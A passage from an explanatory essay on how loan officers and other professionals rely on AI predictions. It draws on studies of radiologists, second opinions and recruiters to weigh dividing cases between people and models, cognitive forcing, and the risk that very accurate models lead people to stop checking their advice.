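Some cases may be better decided by the AI alone or by a person alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which the AI's predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient that the AI lacked did. They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to use the predictions better, each case should usually go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

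Researchers found that radiologists made two mistakes when using the AI. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same evidence.

A loan officer could make the second mistake too. Suppose the average applicant's risk is 10%, and both the officer and the model estimate a particular applicant's risk at 13% because of a short credit history. The officer treats the model's estimate as separate evidence and raises the estimate to about 17%, which counts the credit history twice. The real risk is still 13%, and the bank loses a customer it should have accepted.

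Dividing the cases between the AI and the officers avoids both mistakes because no officer has to combine the AI's advice with their own judgment. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben, two officers who received advice, made 56 and 68 correct decisions on 100 loans. If the AI decided on salaried applicants and officers decided on self-employed applicants without advice, the bank would get 76 right.

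That matches the best the ideal user could do in the example, but only because job type was the sole clue to who would be right. If an officer could also recognise particular salaried applicants the AI had misjudged, the bank would lose those corrections.

Many banks already automate small retail loans and give larger or riskier applications more human attention. That may be the wrong division, because the underwriters in Jansen and colleagues' study did worse than the machine on risky and complex loans. A large loan still justifies more care, but a loan officer adds the most when they can find out something relevant that the model doesn't have, and those cases aren't necessarily the riskiest.

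Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists, so the same division of cases between people and AI may not suit lending. To find out, a lender could randomly assign applications of each type to officers or the model, then compare the profits. It would also have to check whether the law allows a machine to decide alone.

### Making people think again

Cognitive forcing means designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept the advice, for instance by hiding the recommendation for a while or asking for their own estimate first. The best-known study is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), such designs clearly reduce overreliance but can increase underreliance.

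For a lender, that drawback may outweigh the benefit. A screen that makes an officer doubt every recommendation will prompt some useful corrections, but it may also encourage unfounded overrides like those that lost the bank money in earlier examples. It would suit officers who approve whatever the model approves without opening the file, but would be a poor choice for the specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's trial, who already gave the model too little weight.

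Lu and colleagues tested another way to make people reconsider, by showing them a second opinion next to the AI's. Across two experiments, 944 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Second opinions made them follow less of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Their accuracy didn't detectably change. In the first experiment, they took longer and became more confident in the decisions they got right. It made no difference whether they were told the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

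When the first adviser is fairly good, a second adviser's disagreement is a poor sign that the first is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 loans, and a colleague is right 70% of the time, independently of the AI. The colleague would contradict the AI on 14 of its 20 mistakes, but also on 24 of the 80 loans it got right. An officer who sided with the colleague every time they disagreed would make 70 correct decisions, compared with 80 by always following the AI.

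In a third experiment, 336 people could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked followed less bad advice without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is weaker than the others because people chose whether to ask. Among everyone who had the option, the pattern was much the same as before.

None of these experiments involved loans. Before paying for a second opinion on every application, a lender should find out how often the second adviser is right when the model is wrong. A second model fitted to the same past loans may be more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes than a colleague who has visited the business.

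### Can an AI be too good?

People may stop checking an AI that is nearly always right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this as a sensible response to the effort that checking takes. Suppose a loan officer carefully checks advice only if it has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. The officer will check a model's recommendations if it is right 75% of the time, but not if it is right 85% of the time. If the checks catch enough mistakes, the bank does better with the less accurate model.

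Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who decided which of 44 job applicants to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had also measured people's mathematical ability, so each one had a right answer. Recruiters got either no AI or one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or always right. They knew which they had, practised with it, and could earn a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

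Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, and followed its recommendations less often. They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. But when Dell'Acqua counted only whether the decision was right, the difference could be due to chance. The comparison includes only the 81 recruiters who passed an attention check.

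Recruiters with either AI did better than those without one, and those with the perfect AI did best. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a more accurate AI reduces people's effort than that it worsens their decisions.

Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters. They did better with it than less experienced colleagues did, but worse with the other two AIs, because they were more willing to depart from the advice whether or not it was good. An experienced loan officer might likewise work well with a weak model but poorly with a strong one.

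Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that anyone who makes the effort will find the right answer. That is much less realistic for loans, because even a careful officer can't know whether an applicant will repay. On 100 applications, the 75% model makes 25 mistakes and the 85% model makes 15. Officers who check the weaker model's advice must correct more than ten of its 25 mistakes, without spoiling any right advice, to do better than the stronger model does unchecked. In most of the loan experiments with lay participants, people fell far short of that.

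A lender would do better to keep the good model and find another way to keep its officers alert, such as paying them for catching mistakes. It could test their attention by adding a few old applications with known data errors to their normal work and counting how many of the errors they notice.
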